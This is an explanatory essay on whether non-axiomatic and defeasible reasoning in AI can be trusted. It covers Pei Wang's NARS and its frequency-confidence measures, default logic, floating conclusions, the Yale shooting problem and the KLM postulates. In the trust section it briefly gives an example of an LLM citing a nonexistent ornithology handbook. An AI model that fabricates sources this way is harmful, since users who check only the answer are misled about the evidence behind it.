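# Trustworthiness of non-axiomatic reasoning in AI systems: why it remains unsolved

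## What non-axiomatic reasoning is and what trusting it means

Non-axiomatic reasoning is reasoning in which every belief about the world rests on evidence and stays open to revision. It uses no axioms about the world, meaning statements taken as true at the outset and never given up. The name comes from Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who has been building a Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) since the early 1990s, based on a logic he calls Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). People reasoned this way long before it had a name. A doctor does so when she settles on a diagnosis from a few symptoms and drops it after a blood test contradicts it. Neither her patient nor someone relying on a machine that reasons this way gets the guarantee that a proof provides.

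### A bird called Tweety

Suppose you learn that Tweety is a bird. Birds usually fly, so you infer that Tweety flies. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you have good reason to retract the inference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) observes of this stock example. The conclusion was wrong even though the inference was reasonable and both premises were true.

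In deduction, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. That conclusion still follows if you add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, so you get a contradiction, which you can resolve only by giving up a premise (here, "all birds fly"). Logicians call this kind of reasoning monotonic because new premises can add conclusions but never remove them, whereas in a nonmonotonic logic a new premise can remove a conclusion.

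"Birds fly", in its everyday sense, is a default, which is a rule that holds unless there is an exception. A conclusion drawn from a default is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable given present information but you may have to withdraw it when you learn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the arguments behind such conclusions as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid".

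We can't get back to deduction by writing the exceptions into the rule, because we haven't met all of them yet and may not be able to imagine some of them. A rule that all birds fly except penguins, kiwis, ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings is still incomplete. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to give machines a formal language for reasoning about actions. To plan anything, a machine has to presume that an action will succeed once a short list of prerequisites holds and that an event will leave most conditions unchanged, without being able to prove either.

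A defeater is information that overturns a defeasible conclusion, and the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. For example, learning that Tweety is a penguin rebuts the conclusion that Tweety flies, since penguins don't fly. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion without supporting the opposite. If you learn that Tweety lives in a sanctuary that takes in injured birds along with healthy ones, being a bird is no longer a strong reason to think Tweety flies, but you haven't learned that Tweety can't fly. An engine should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly in the first case and something closer to "I can't tell" in the second, so an engine that treats both kinds of defeater alike will get one of the cases wrong.

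### How much a reasoner takes for granted

Wang's *Types of inference systems*, part of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, classifies reasoning systems by the knowledge and resources they are assumed to have. A pure-axiomatic system starts from axioms true in some model of its domain, applies rules that derive only true conclusions from true premises, and has an algorithm that settles any given statement in finite time. It has sufficient knowledge and resources for its problems. Wang thinks people can build such systems only in limited mathematical domains.

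A semi-axiomatic system gives up only part of this. Wang puts many of the non-classical logics in this category, along with various systems for commonsense reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty and machine learning. He also considers the simplest fallback, answering "I don't know" whenever the system can't guarantee a perfect solution, but objects that doing nothing is very often worse than acting on an imperfect answer.

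A non-axiomatic system drops all the assumptions together. It works under what Wang calls insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that it never has all the relevant facts, nor the time to use all those it has. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) spells this out as finite processing capacity, work in real time, and openness to unexpected tasks. A NARS may therefore change its answer because new evidence has arrived, or merely because it has had more time to process what it already had. Wang accepts that such a system can neither reach absolute truth nor know how far its beliefs are from it, which bears directly on trust.

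"Non-axiomatic" describes the system's beliefs about the world. The designers of NARS still supply its formal language, its inference rules and the mechanism for selecting what to work on next. A user has to judge those too, because being able to revise beliefs doesn't help if the revision rule is bad.

Wang has a stake in this classification, which puts his own system in the third class and most of its rivals in the second. A specialist in probability would probably not accept the word "semi". But the classification is based on what each engine takes for granted, and that is worth asking about any of them.

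### Counting evidence

A default such as "birds fly" comes with no number attached. NAL attaches two. The positive evidence for a statement, w+, is the amount of evidence in its favour, and the total evidence, w, is the positive evidence plus the negative. For "ravens are black", Wang's course notes *Measurements of Uncertainty* count black ravens as positive evidence and ravens of other colours as negative, while things that aren't ravens don't count at all. From these two amounts NAL defines

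f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + k)

where f is the frequency, c is the confidence, and k is a positive constant, usually 1.

If you have watched ten birds and nine of them flew, then w+ = 9 and w = 10, so f = 9/10 = 0.9 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91. If you had watched a hundred birds and ninety flew, f would still be 0.9, but c would be 100/101, or about 0.99. If the next bird doesn't fly, the frequency drops to 9/11, about 0.82, in the small sample, but only to 90/101, about 0.89, in the large one.

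Confidence measures only how much evidence there is, and therefore how hard it is for new evidence to change the frequency. Wang interprets k as a horizon, a fixed amount of future evidence to compare with past evidence. With k = 1, the horizon is one more observation, after which the frequency of our ten-bird belief must lie between 9/11 (if the next bird doesn't fly) and 10/11 (if it does). The width of that interval, 1/11, equals 1 − c.

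Confidence is not the probability that a statement is true. According to the course notes, high confidence doesn't mean that a statement is closer to reality, or that its frequency is closer to the true probability. Ten thousand observations of birds at one airfield would give a confidence very near 1 but no information about penguins. Confidence also depends on the value chosen for k, which is a convention. In 1993, when Wang presented *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, NARS used k = 2. That setting gives our ten birds a confidence of 10/12, about 0.83, although the evidence and the frequency are unchanged. Confidence values from versions of the system with different k are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

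Using two numbers separates missing evidence from negative evidence, a distinction that one number blurs. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, points out that a statement outside the system's memory is unknown, with c = 0, whereas a totally false statement has f = 0 and c above 0. The output therefore shows whether the system has no evidence that Tweety flies or plenty of evidence that Tweety doesn't.

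Xu notes, however, that a running NARS doesn't calculate f and c by counting cases. It receives them with the input or derives them from other beliefs, and the counting definition only fixes the unit of measurement. A belief with f = 0.9 and c = 0.91 therefore has the same standing as one that rests on ten observations. It may actually rest on ten observations, or a programmer may have entered the two numbers because they looked about right.

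A default also differs from a frequency. The encyclopedia's entry on defeasible reasoning cites an argument by Nicholas Asher and Francis Pelletier that "birds fly" could stay true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless, because the sentence is about what is normal for birds. The frequency of flight among the survivors would be zero. An engine that treats the sentence as a default and one that treats it as a frequency can therefore reach different conclusions about whether Tweety flies, even when both work correctly.

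### The engines

Default logic, which Ray Reiter published in 1980, adds default rules to ordinary logic. A default rule lets the reasoner draw a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts, including conclusions drawn from other defaults. This condition is circular, so the reasoner has to look for a stable set of beliefs that satisfies all the rules together. There may be no such set, or there may be several that contradict one another. In the usual example, Quakers are pacifists by default, Republicans are not pacifists by default, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic allows one stable set in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't.

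Argument-based reasoners build the arguments for and against a claim and work out which survive. For Pollock, a conclusion has warrant if an ultimately undefeated argument supports it, with premises drawn from all of one's evidence. He says "ultimately" because a defeater can itself be defeated. If the report that Tweety is a penguin turns out to be a joke, the argument that Tweety can fly stands again. Phan Minh Dung showed in 1995 how such formal argumentation can define a nonmonotonic logic.

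A probabilistic network, of which the Bayesian network is the best-known kind, is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose links carry conditional probabilities. It might give Tweety a 90% chance of flying given "bird" and a chance near zero given "bird and penguin". Learning the second fact lowers the probability without any change to the network. Wang (2011) objects in *Formalization of Evidence* that a single number such as a probability doesn't carry enough information for a reasoner to revise it, since 90% is the same number whether it comes from ten birds or ten thousand. Probabilists answer this by keeping a whole distribution over the unknown frequency. Wang says in his course notes that this kind of higher-order probability doesn't fully meet the need.

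NARS stores sentences in a formal language called Narsese, records a frequency and confidence for each belief, and spends its limited time on the sentences that currently have priority. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes this as an ongoing process of drawing, revising and prioritizing conclusions. Evidence against a belief lowers its frequency, whereas a defeater in default logic would delete the belief. The logic has nine levels, which *DriftScript* (2026), a paper on a programming language for such systems, lists from simple statements such as "a raven is a kind of bird" up to planning and self-monitoring. Several implementations exist, including OpenNARS and ONA, which are both in use, but not all of them cover the whole design. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang gives the second edition of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2025) as the up-to-date formal account.

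A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text that produces its reasoning as text, without fixed rules of inference. It will very likely conclude that Tweety the bird can fly, and withdraw that conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. But it has no stored rule "birds usually fly" that a user could look up, along with the number of birds that support it. LLMs belong in this comparison because their conclusions are just as defeasible and far more people rely on them, although neither LLMs nor default logic is non-axiomatic in Wang's sense.

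### Relying and trusting

"Trustworthy AI" has no agreed meaning. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, identifies four competing views of trust behind the phrase: as something to measure, as a social contract, as a question of power, and as everyday verification. The checks someone can run on a reasoning engine fall mostly under measurement and everyday verification.

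Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) illustrates the difference with a tax advisor. You know that he is careless, but you also know that his boss regularly audits his work, so you have good reason to rely on him to get your taxes right. You still don't trust him. Trusting a person involves more than relying on them, and a person who breaks that trust betrays you in a way that a parachute that fails to open does not.

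Pritchard argues that generative AI can't be a candidate for personal trust. An informant who deserves that trust has to present what they believe to be true, and on his view a system that only mimics human thought believes nothing. Some researchers dispute that LLMs lack beliefs. NARS uses "belief" as a technical term for a stored sentence with two numbers attached, and it would be odd to feel betrayed by one. That leaves the trust we place in objects, which is largely reliance, so the question is when reliance is appropriate.

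Pritchard argues that a good success rate isn't enough. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable but not safe, because it could easily fail to open. He makes the same point about belief with a lottery ticket. If you conclude from the long odds that your ticket has lost, you will almost certainly be right, but you don't know that it has lost. You would know if you read the result in a respected newspaper. He concludes that generative AI resembles the parachute because it is generally accurate but apt to produce fabrications at any moment.

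Pritchard gives no figures for generative AI's general accuracy or its rate of fabrication, so his conclusion about it depends on how plausible his description is. His distinction is harder to dismiss, and it raises a difficulty for non-axiomatic reasoning in particular. A NARS that has seen a million losing tickets and no winner will believe that tickets lose with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.999999, which are about the highest values it could report. Pritchard would still not count its belief that this ticket has lost as knowledge, because the belief rests on the odds. The line may be less sharp than he draws it, since newspapers also misprint things, perhaps more often than once in several million times. But a track record can't show whether an engine comes close to failing every time, and finding that out requires looking at how it works.

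Trusting an engine is also different from trusting one of its conclusions. Suppose an engine has answered 1,000 questions about whether particular birds fly, getting all 950 about ordinary birds right and all 50 about penguins wrong. Someone might well trust it because of its 95% record, but for a person asking about a penguin, the relevant figure is zero. Conversely, an engine with a poor record may produce a conclusion along with the ten observations behind it. A user who checks those observations can accept the conclusion without trusting the engine, as with the audited tax advisor. Pritchard similarly thinks people can gain knowledge from generative AI as long as they have independent support for its output.

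### Four things a user might want

When an engine reports that Tweety flies, its user could be asking for any of the following:

1. The conclusion is true. Tweety does in fact fly.
2. The evidence supports it. Given what the engine had to go on, this was the right thing to conclude.
3. The stated confidence is accurate. If the engine puts the chance at 90%, then about nine in ten of the claims it marks in this way prove true.
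4. Acting on it is safe. If the conclusion is wrong, the damage is no worse than the user can accept.

(Safety in the fourth sense is about consequences. Pritchard's safety, which is about how easily the source could have been wrong, is closer to a stricter version of the first.)

Suppose an engine has only two facts in memory, that Tweety is a bird and that nine of the ten birds observed so far flew. It concludes that Tweety flies, with a chance of 90%. Tweety is in fact a penguin, so the conclusion is false and fails the first demand. It meets the second because nothing in the evidence suggested a penguin. It may well meet the third. If the engine made the same claim about a thousand birds, with no other information about them, and 900 flew, then its 90% was accurate even though Tweety was among the 100 that didn't.

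Whether it meets the fourth depends on what the user does next. If the user concludes that Tweety can fly but Tweety is a penguin, putting a lid on the cage is merely unnecessary, while dropping Tweety from a tenth-floor balcony kills him. The conclusion, the evidence and the 90% are the same in both cases.

A conclusion can also be true but unsupported. An LLM that correctly answers that penguins don't fly, but cites an ornithology handbook that doesn't exist, meets the first demand and not the second. A user who checks only the answer won't discover that the source is made up.

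The third demand can't be applied directly to NARS because it requires a probability, and the confidence value c isn't one. A confidence of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of such statements will turn out true. To get a forecast that can be tested, a user would have to use the frequency or compute a forecast from both the frequency and the confidence.

NAL is designed for the second of the four, but the person on the balcony needs the fourth. Wang judges a conclusion by the knowledge and resources available to the system at the time, not by an objective reality. *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (2009), which proposed NAL for reasoning over linked data on the web, likewise found that its conclusions are consistent with what the system knows but not guaranteed to be true.

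## Deciding what counts as a correct conclusion

To check whether an engine drew the right conclusion from its evidence, you have to know what the right conclusion was. Everyone who follows the rules of arithmetic gets the same total for a sum, but in defeasible reasoning, specialists can disagree about what follows from the same few facts and rules.

### Two answers from one set of rules

Logicians call the case of Nixon, the Quaker and Republican, the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram. Default logic writes each rule as a prerequisite, a consistency condition and a conclusion, so the two rules here are

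Quaker : pacifist / pacifist

Republican : not pacifist / not pacifist

The upper rule reads "if someone is a Quaker, and it is consistent to suppose that he is a pacifist, conclude that he is a pacifist".

Reiter calls a stable set of beliefs an extension. An extension contains all the known facts and everything that follows from its members by deduction. It also contains the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite it includes and whose condition it doesn't contradict, and nothing beyond what these requirements force. If we start from the two facts about Nixon and apply the Quaker default, we conclude that he is a pacifist. This blocks the Republican default, so the extension is complete. The rules equally allow us to apply the Republican default first, which blocks the Quaker default and gives an extension in which Nixon is not a pacifist.

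*Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) compares three policies for what the engine should report. One is to pick a single extension and stay with it, which is roughly what people do when they settle on one coherent view of a muddled situation. Two copies of the same engine could then give opposite answers about Nixon, and a checker would have to mark both as correct.

Alternatively, the engine could accept whatever appears in at least one extension. It would then accept that Nixon is a pacifist and also accept that he isn't, but not the single statement that he both is and isn't, because no extension contains that contradiction. Horty considers reading these outputs more weakly, as "there is good reason to believe that Nixon is a pacifist" and "there is good reason to believe that he isn't". This reading removes the contradiction but doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist.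 Logicians call both of these policies credulous.

A sceptical engine accepts only what appears in every extension. It concludes that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, but draws no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist. This policy gives a single, consistent set of conclusions, and most people find the result sensible in Nixon's case. As a general standard, however, it accepts too much in some cases and too little in others.

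### When conflicting arguments share a conclusion

Matthew Ginsberg extended the Nixon example. In his version, Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically extreme about the use of force. Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, so he is extreme in both. The sceptical engine therefore accepts "Nixon is extreme", although no single argument for it survives in both extensions. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta named such results floating conclusions.

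Ginsberg thought the conclusion obviously right. Horty disagrees, and his main counterexample is about a man whose parents are both about to die, each with half a million dollars to leave. The man wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least half a million within six weeks. His brother, who has never been known to be wrong, writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother but their mother is leaving hers to the man. His equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister but their father is leaving his to the man. The letters contradict each other, but both imply that the man will inherit half a million dollars.

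An engine that accepts whatever holds in every extension concludes that the son will inherit, which would justify paying the deposit. Horty would not pay, and he reports that most people he has asked are also suspicious of the conclusion. At least one letter is wrong, so both may be, and the father's money may go to the brother and the mother's to the sister. Horty argues that accepting a floating conclusion like this one means assuming that one of the extensions must be correct, which a sceptic need not assume.

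He offers a test in which only the brother writes at first. The man could reasonably rely on that letter, as people rely on a bank's word that money has arrived. If the sister's letter then lowers the man's confidence that he will inherit, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument, and a cautious reasoner may treat the two differently.

A rough calculation shows that whether his confidence should fall depends on how the siblings might have gone wrong. Suppose that four arrangements are equally likely (he inherits from his father, his mother, both or neither), and that each sibling reports the true one 99% of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random. After the brother's letter, the chance that he inherits nothing is 0.33%. If the siblings err independently, the sister's letter lowers that chance to 0.17%, even though it contradicts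 the brother's. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the parents have cut him out and told each sibling a comforting story about the other parent's will, the chance that he inherits nothing is about 0.7% after the first letter and 38% after the second. The defaults "what the brother writes is true" and "what the sister writes is true" don't indicate which of these situations he is in.

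Prakken makes a similar point in reply in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*. He thinks readers of the yacht story silently add a default that people tell the truth about their intentions, then drop it when they learn that the parents have told their children different things. Writing down both the default and its undercutting defeater adds extensions in which the man inherits nothing, so the conclusion that he will inherit no longer holds in every extension. For Prakken, the story shows that the inference is defeasible, like every other inference in the field, not that it is invalid.

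Prakken also gives a case in which accepting the floating conclusion seems right. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, and has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Both the Dutch and Norwegians like ice skating, so he presumably does too. The conflict over his nationality gives no reason to doubt either generalization about skating. By contrast, if one witness testifies that the suspect stabbed the victim and another that the suspect shot him, each damages the other's credibility, and Prakken agrees with Horty that it doesn't yet follow that the suspect killed the victim. He proposes an explicit rule that sources who contradict each other undercut each other.

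The remedy works, but someone has to know when to apply it. Horty had already objected to a different repair, which splits each letter into two claims to remove the unwanted conclusion. He called this "wishful formalization", meaning that the person who writes the inputs does the work that the logic should do. Prakken agrees that formalizations shouldn't be adjusted one example at a time until the result is right, and asks for general principles for choosing them. His rule about conflicting sources is one such principle, but it doesn't cover every case. *On Floating Conclusions*, which collects the examples from the literature, still describes the question as open and proposes accepting floating conclusions by default while allowing reasons to reject them.

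Two of Horty's other examples show why the form of an argument isn't enough to decide whether to accept its conclusion. By default, people live where they work, and also where their spouse lives. Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one of those cities. Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia. By the same reasoning, she lives in College Park or Alexandria, but the couple could just as well live in Washington, within easy reach of both jobs. The two cases differ in the distance between the cities, which the defaults leave out.

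The stakes may matter as well. If the deposit on the yacht were one dollar, many people would pay it. Horty replies that if the stakes affect what follows, a logic would have to grade statements by how firmly the premises support them, rather than simply sort them into those that follow and those that don't.

### The gun that unloads itself

People disagree about the answer in the yacht example. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) found a problem that the leading logics failed to answer correctly, even though everybody agrees on the answer. It became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person who was alive at the start. The question is whether that person is dead afterwards.

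They wrote four axioms, which in words are:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If anyone fires the gun while it is loaded, the person becomes dead, and this counts as an exception to his staying alive.
4. A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless there is an exception for that fact and that event.

The fourth axiom is meant to solve a problem McCarthy and Hayes met in the 1960s, when they had to state separately everything that an action leaves unchanged. For the axiom to be useful, the reasoner must assume that exceptions are rare. McCarthy's method for this, circumscription, accepts only states of affairs with minimal exceptions. A state is minimal if no other state consistent with the axioms drops some of its exceptions without adding new ones. A conclusion follows if it holds in every minimal state, which is the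 sceptical policy again.

We can work forward in time. The person is alive, and nothing forces an exception when someone loads the gun, so he is still alive afterwards and the gun is loaded. Nothing forces an exception during the wait, so the gun stays loaded. Then someone fires the gun, and by axiom 3 he dies. The only exception is to his staying alive when the gun is fired.

We can also reason backward, starting from the assumption that the shot brings no exception, so the person survives. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded when it went off. But it was loaded just after the loading, so by axiom 4 it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is an exception. This outcome also has one exception. The axioms can't all hold without at least one, so both outcomes are minimal.

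| | After loading | After waiting | After firing | The one exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | "alive" ends at the shot |
| Unintended outcome | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | "loaded" ends during the wait |

No axiom links waiting to unloading a gun. The formalism allows this exception only because it avoids another one later. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what the two outcomes share, so it can conclude only that the person is alive or dead at the end of the story. Suspending judgement between two extensions was sensible in the Nixon example, but here one of the two is absurd, and the formalism cannot tell the two cases apart. Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem also arises in Reiter's default logic and in the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent.

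Researchers soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the outcome in which exceptions happen as late as possible. Because the shot comes after the wait, this selects the outcome in which the person dies. Vladimir Lifschitz revised circumscription so that its user can state the order in which to minimize exceptions, earlier ones first. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg started from the idea that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on the history that led to it. They remarked that the problem had already attracted so many responses that it was hard to imagine what another could add.

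Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed by the early repairs. Circumscription was meant to be one general method of assuming as little abnormality as possible. In the repaired versions, someone first decides which outcome is right, then finds a preference that selects it, and the logic only encodes that preference. Shoham's preference for late exceptions also has limits. Hanks and McDermott point out that if years had passed between loading and firing, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. And if you park a car on Monday and find it gone on Wednesday, Shoham's preference implies that it vanished at the last possible moment, for which you have no evidence.

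The shooting problem succeeded as a test by intuition. The logics dated from around 1980, and researchers had studied their technical properties closely without finding this failure. Two people found it by writing out a small practical problem whose answer they already knew. An agreed answer to one case can rule out a logic, but it isn't enough to choose a replacement. Several different repairs correctly conclude that the person dies. Because their inventors designed them to reach that conclusion, it is weak evidence that they will get the next case right.

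### Where specialists' intuitions differ

*A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) compares systems for a simple kind of default reasoning, in which classes pass their usual properties down to their members. The systems agree on easy cases. For example, elephants are usually grey, but royal elephants are not. Clyde is a royal elephant, so Clyde isn't grey, because information about the narrower class overrides information about the wider one.

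If Clyde is also an African elephant, Erik Sandewall argued, he is still plainly not grey, since African elephants are grey only because elephants are. A stricter rule, from Touretzky's earlier work, treats Clyde's colour as ambiguous. Sandewall's answer looks better for Clyde, but it is less convincing when the same diagram has different labels. Suppose that men drink beer, that marines and chaplains are men, that chaplains don't drink beer, and that George is a marine chaplain. Sandewall's rule implies that George doesn't drink beer, but Touretzky and colleagues are much less sure of this conclusion. They would want to know how common beer drinking is among marines, which the diagram can't represent.

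"Sceptical" can mean several things. Suppose pacifists tend to be anti-military, football fans tend not to be, and Nixon is a football fan. One kind of sceptic declines to say whether Nixon is a pacifist, and so discards the argument that he is anti-military because he is a pacifist. Nothing then opposes the argument from football, so this sceptic concludes that he isn't anti-military. A more cautious sceptic reasons that Nixon might be a pacifist, and so might be anti-military, and suspends judgement on both questions. Prakken considers the first attitude self-defeating, because a supposedly stricter scepticism ends up accepting more conclusions.

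The systems also differ on whether a subclass must share every ambiguity of the class above it, and whether "elephants are grey" and "elephants are not grey" contradict each other if no elephants exist. Touretzky and colleagues regard all the systems as theoretically sound and suggest there may be no single best one. If so, an engine can implement its logic perfectly and still give an answer that a competent specialist would reject.

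### Rules for how conclusions fit together

Another approach is to stop arguing about individual answers and ask what any reasonable set of answers must look like. Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed a list of such requirements, or postulates, in 1990. They concern statements of the form "if A, normally B". Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Defeasible Reasoning on Concepts*, set them out in symbols, and in words they come to this:

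- Reflexivity: if A, normally A.
- Left logical equivalence: premises that are logically equivalent have the same normal consequences.
- Right weakening: if A normally implies B, and C follows from B by deduction, then A normally implies C.
- Cut: if birds normally have feathers, and birds with feathers normally fly, then birds normally fly.
- Cautious monotony: if birds normally have feathers and birds normally fly, then birds with feathers normally fly.
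- Or: if Quakers normally vote and Republicans normally vote, then people who are Quakers or Republicans normally vote.

A further postulate, rational monotony, is stronger than cautious monotony. Under it, if birds normally fly, then green birds normally fly too, unless birds are normally not green. This lets an engine ignore irrelevant details without a separate rule for each. It doesn't imply that penguins normally fly, because birds are normally not penguins.

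These requirements are useful in practice because you can test them without knowing the facts. For example, a default-logic engine can violate cautious monotony with two odd but legitimate defaults. One is that the meeting is on Monday unless something rules that out. The other is that if the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, it isn't on Monday, unless something rules that out. With no other information, only the first default can apply, so the engine concludes that the meeting is on Monday, and therefore that it is on Monday or Tuesday. If you then enter "Monday or Tuesday" as a fact, the second default can apply before the first, which creates a second extension with the meeting on Tuesday. A sceptical engine therefore drops "Monday" when it is given a fact it had already concluded, which is a defect regardless of when the meeting is.

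The postulates don't hold for every purpose. Ding and colleagues adapt them to reasoning about concepts, where the Or rule fails. One of their examples has four devices: a Walkman with audio, a television with a screen, a router with internet, and a BlackBerry with all three. In this setting, a concept covers everything that shares a given set of features. The audio devices and screen devices have no feature that they all share, so the concept "audio or screen" covers all four devices, including the router, which has neither. Something can therefore be normal for audio devices and for screen devices without being normal for the combined concept.

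The postulates place no limit on how wrong an engine can be. An engine that satisfies the basic ones behaves as if it ranked possible states of affairs from more to less normal, and concluded whatever holds in the most normal ones that fit the premise. The postulates don't require this ranking to resemble the world. If we swap "flies" with "doesn't fly" throughout the beliefs of an engine that satisfies all of them, it will conclude that birds normally can't fly and penguins can. It will still satisfy every postulate, because the postulates don't depend on what the beliefs are about.

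### Support by the available evidence

In his lecture notes *Evidence and Uncertainty*, Wang instead treats a conclusion of a non-axiomatic system as valid if the available evidence supports it. NARS can pool evidence for and against the same statement, so it doesn't choose between extensions. Suppose the argument from Nixon's religion counts as ten observations, nine of which favour his being a pacifist, and the argument from his party counts as ten, only one of which does. NARS combines them into a single answer with a frequency of 10/20, or 0.5, which shows that the evidence is divided, and a confidence of 20/21, or about 0.95.

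The obvious objection to calling a conclusion valid because it is well supported is that it can still be false, as it was for Tweety the penguin. Wang's notes give the example of someone who has seen 100 ravens, all of them black. If the next raven is white, the prediction that it would be black was valid but wrong.

Wang replies that the alternative standard is out of reach. Traditional systems justify an inference by showing that its conclusions are correct, or at least probably correct, about the world or about future observations. That requires a guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and, as David Hume argued, experience can't supply one. A system with insufficient knowledge and resources can justify its conclusions only by the part of its own experience that it has had time to consult. Wang thinks this is one of several standards of validity, each suited to a different type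 of system.

This is a persuasive defence of the reasoner, since nobody should blame an engine for a white raven it had no reason to expect. It is less helpful to a person deciding whether to rely on the engine, who can wait for the outcomes and count how many of its valid conclusions turn out true. Hume's argument rules out a guarantee, but a record of 95% true conclusions is still better than one of 60%.

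The word "available" also allows many mistaken conclusions to count as valid. According to the notes, when resources are limited, validity means dividing effort most efficiently among all the system's tasks. Suppose the system had a report in memory that Tweety is a penguin but hadn't read it because other tasks were more urgent. The conclusion that Tweety flies could still be valid in Wang's sense, though a user could fairly object that the system already had the evidence against it.

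The word "supports" is no easier to interpret. Anyone can count black ravens, but in the yacht story both sides have the same two letters and disagree about whether the letters support the belief that the man will inherit. You would have to settle the dispute between Horty and Prakken before you could apply Wang's definition there.

### Fixing the answers first

Without an agreed general standard, a user can still set a local one. Sandewall suggested that researchers build a catalogue of problematic cases and compare systems by how they handle each, and Touretzky and colleagues took up the idea. Someone choosing an engine should write down the intended answers before picking the logic, because afterwards it is tempting to adjust the wording of a case, or one's opinion of the right answer, to fit what the engine produces. It also helps to hold some cases back from whoever builds or tunes the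 engine, because a repair can easily fit only the example that prompted it. The same applies to tests of LLMs.

The answers have to come from people, and Prakken warns that their intuitions are unreliable. Logicians have seen too many formalisms to be neutral, while untrained people may misunderstand the pattern in question, and training them passes on the logicians' bias. One counterexample refutes a rule in deduction, but in defeasible reasoning an apparent counterexample may just contain an extra fact that somebody assumed without saying so. Prakken therefore recommends looking for a hidden assumption when a case is puzzling. He holds that the right principles vary with the domain, so a hospital should write its list with doctors and a court with lawyers.

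Each entry on the list should contain the facts in ordinary language, the intended answer, the background knowledge that answer relies on and the consequences of a mistake. The permitted answers must include "suspend judgement" and a request for more information. In Prakken's example, a judge hears one witness report a stabbing and another report a shooting, draws no conclusion yet and asks whether the witnesses heard any sound.

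Where the experts disagree, the entry should record both answers and what information would settle the question. For George the marine chaplain, that is the rate of beer drinking among marines. Either answer is acceptable in such a case, but the engine's user should know in advance which one it will give. The list will also need additions as researchers find new cases. Fourteen years after Reiter published default logic, Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) presented cases that default logic, circumscription and Pollock's own argument-based theory all tended to get wrong.

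## Checking the rules that combine uncertain statements

A list of intended answers tests an engine one case at a time. But NARS reaches most of its conclusions by combining earlier ones, so a faulty combining rule can cause errors in answers that aren't on the list. The rules are short enough to check on paper.

Each rule in NAL has a pattern, which determines what conclusion follows from the premises, and a formula, which calculates the conclusion's frequency and confidence from those of the premises. The pattern resembles Aristotle's syllogisms, as in "robins are birds, birds are animals, so robins are animals". Most of the disagreement is about the formulas.

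### Where NAL's formulas come from

Revision is the easiest rule to justify. It pools two separate bodies of evidence about the same statement by adding the amounts:

w+ = w1+ + w2+

w = w1 + w2

With k = 1, the definition of confidence gives w = c/(1 − c), so we can convert two beliefs into amounts of evidence, add them, and convert the result back. Wang (2012), in *NAL-Examples*, pools "birds swim" at (1, 0.8) with "birds swim" at (0, 0.5), where the first number in each pair is the frequency and the second the confidence. The two beliefs are worth four positive observations and one negative, so the result is 4/5 and 5/6, or (0.8, 0.83). With w1 = c1/(1 − c1) and w2 = c2/(1 − c2), the rule for any two beliefs is

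f = (w1·f1 + w2·f2) / (w1 + w2)

c = (w1 + w2) / (w1 + w2 + 1)

The new frequency is an average of the old ones, weighted by the amount of evidence behind each.

If the two bodies of evidence overlap, NAL keeps the more confident belief instead of adding, to avoid counting anything twice.

Addition doesn't work for the other rules, because their premises and conclusion are different statements, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for another. In a draft of his book on the logic, Wang (2012) therefore starts with the extreme cases in which every number is 0 or 1. He works out what the conclusion should be in those cases and writes the answer with "and", "or" and "not". He then extends it to the numbers in between by replacing "x and y" with x·y, "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and "not x" with 1 − x.

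Take deduction from "birds are animals" (f1, c1) and "robins are birds" (f2, c2). The conclusion "robins are animals" should be positive only if both premises are positive, so its frequency is "f1 and f2". It should have support only if both premises are positive and both have support themselves. This gives

f = f1·f2

c = f1·f2·c1·c2

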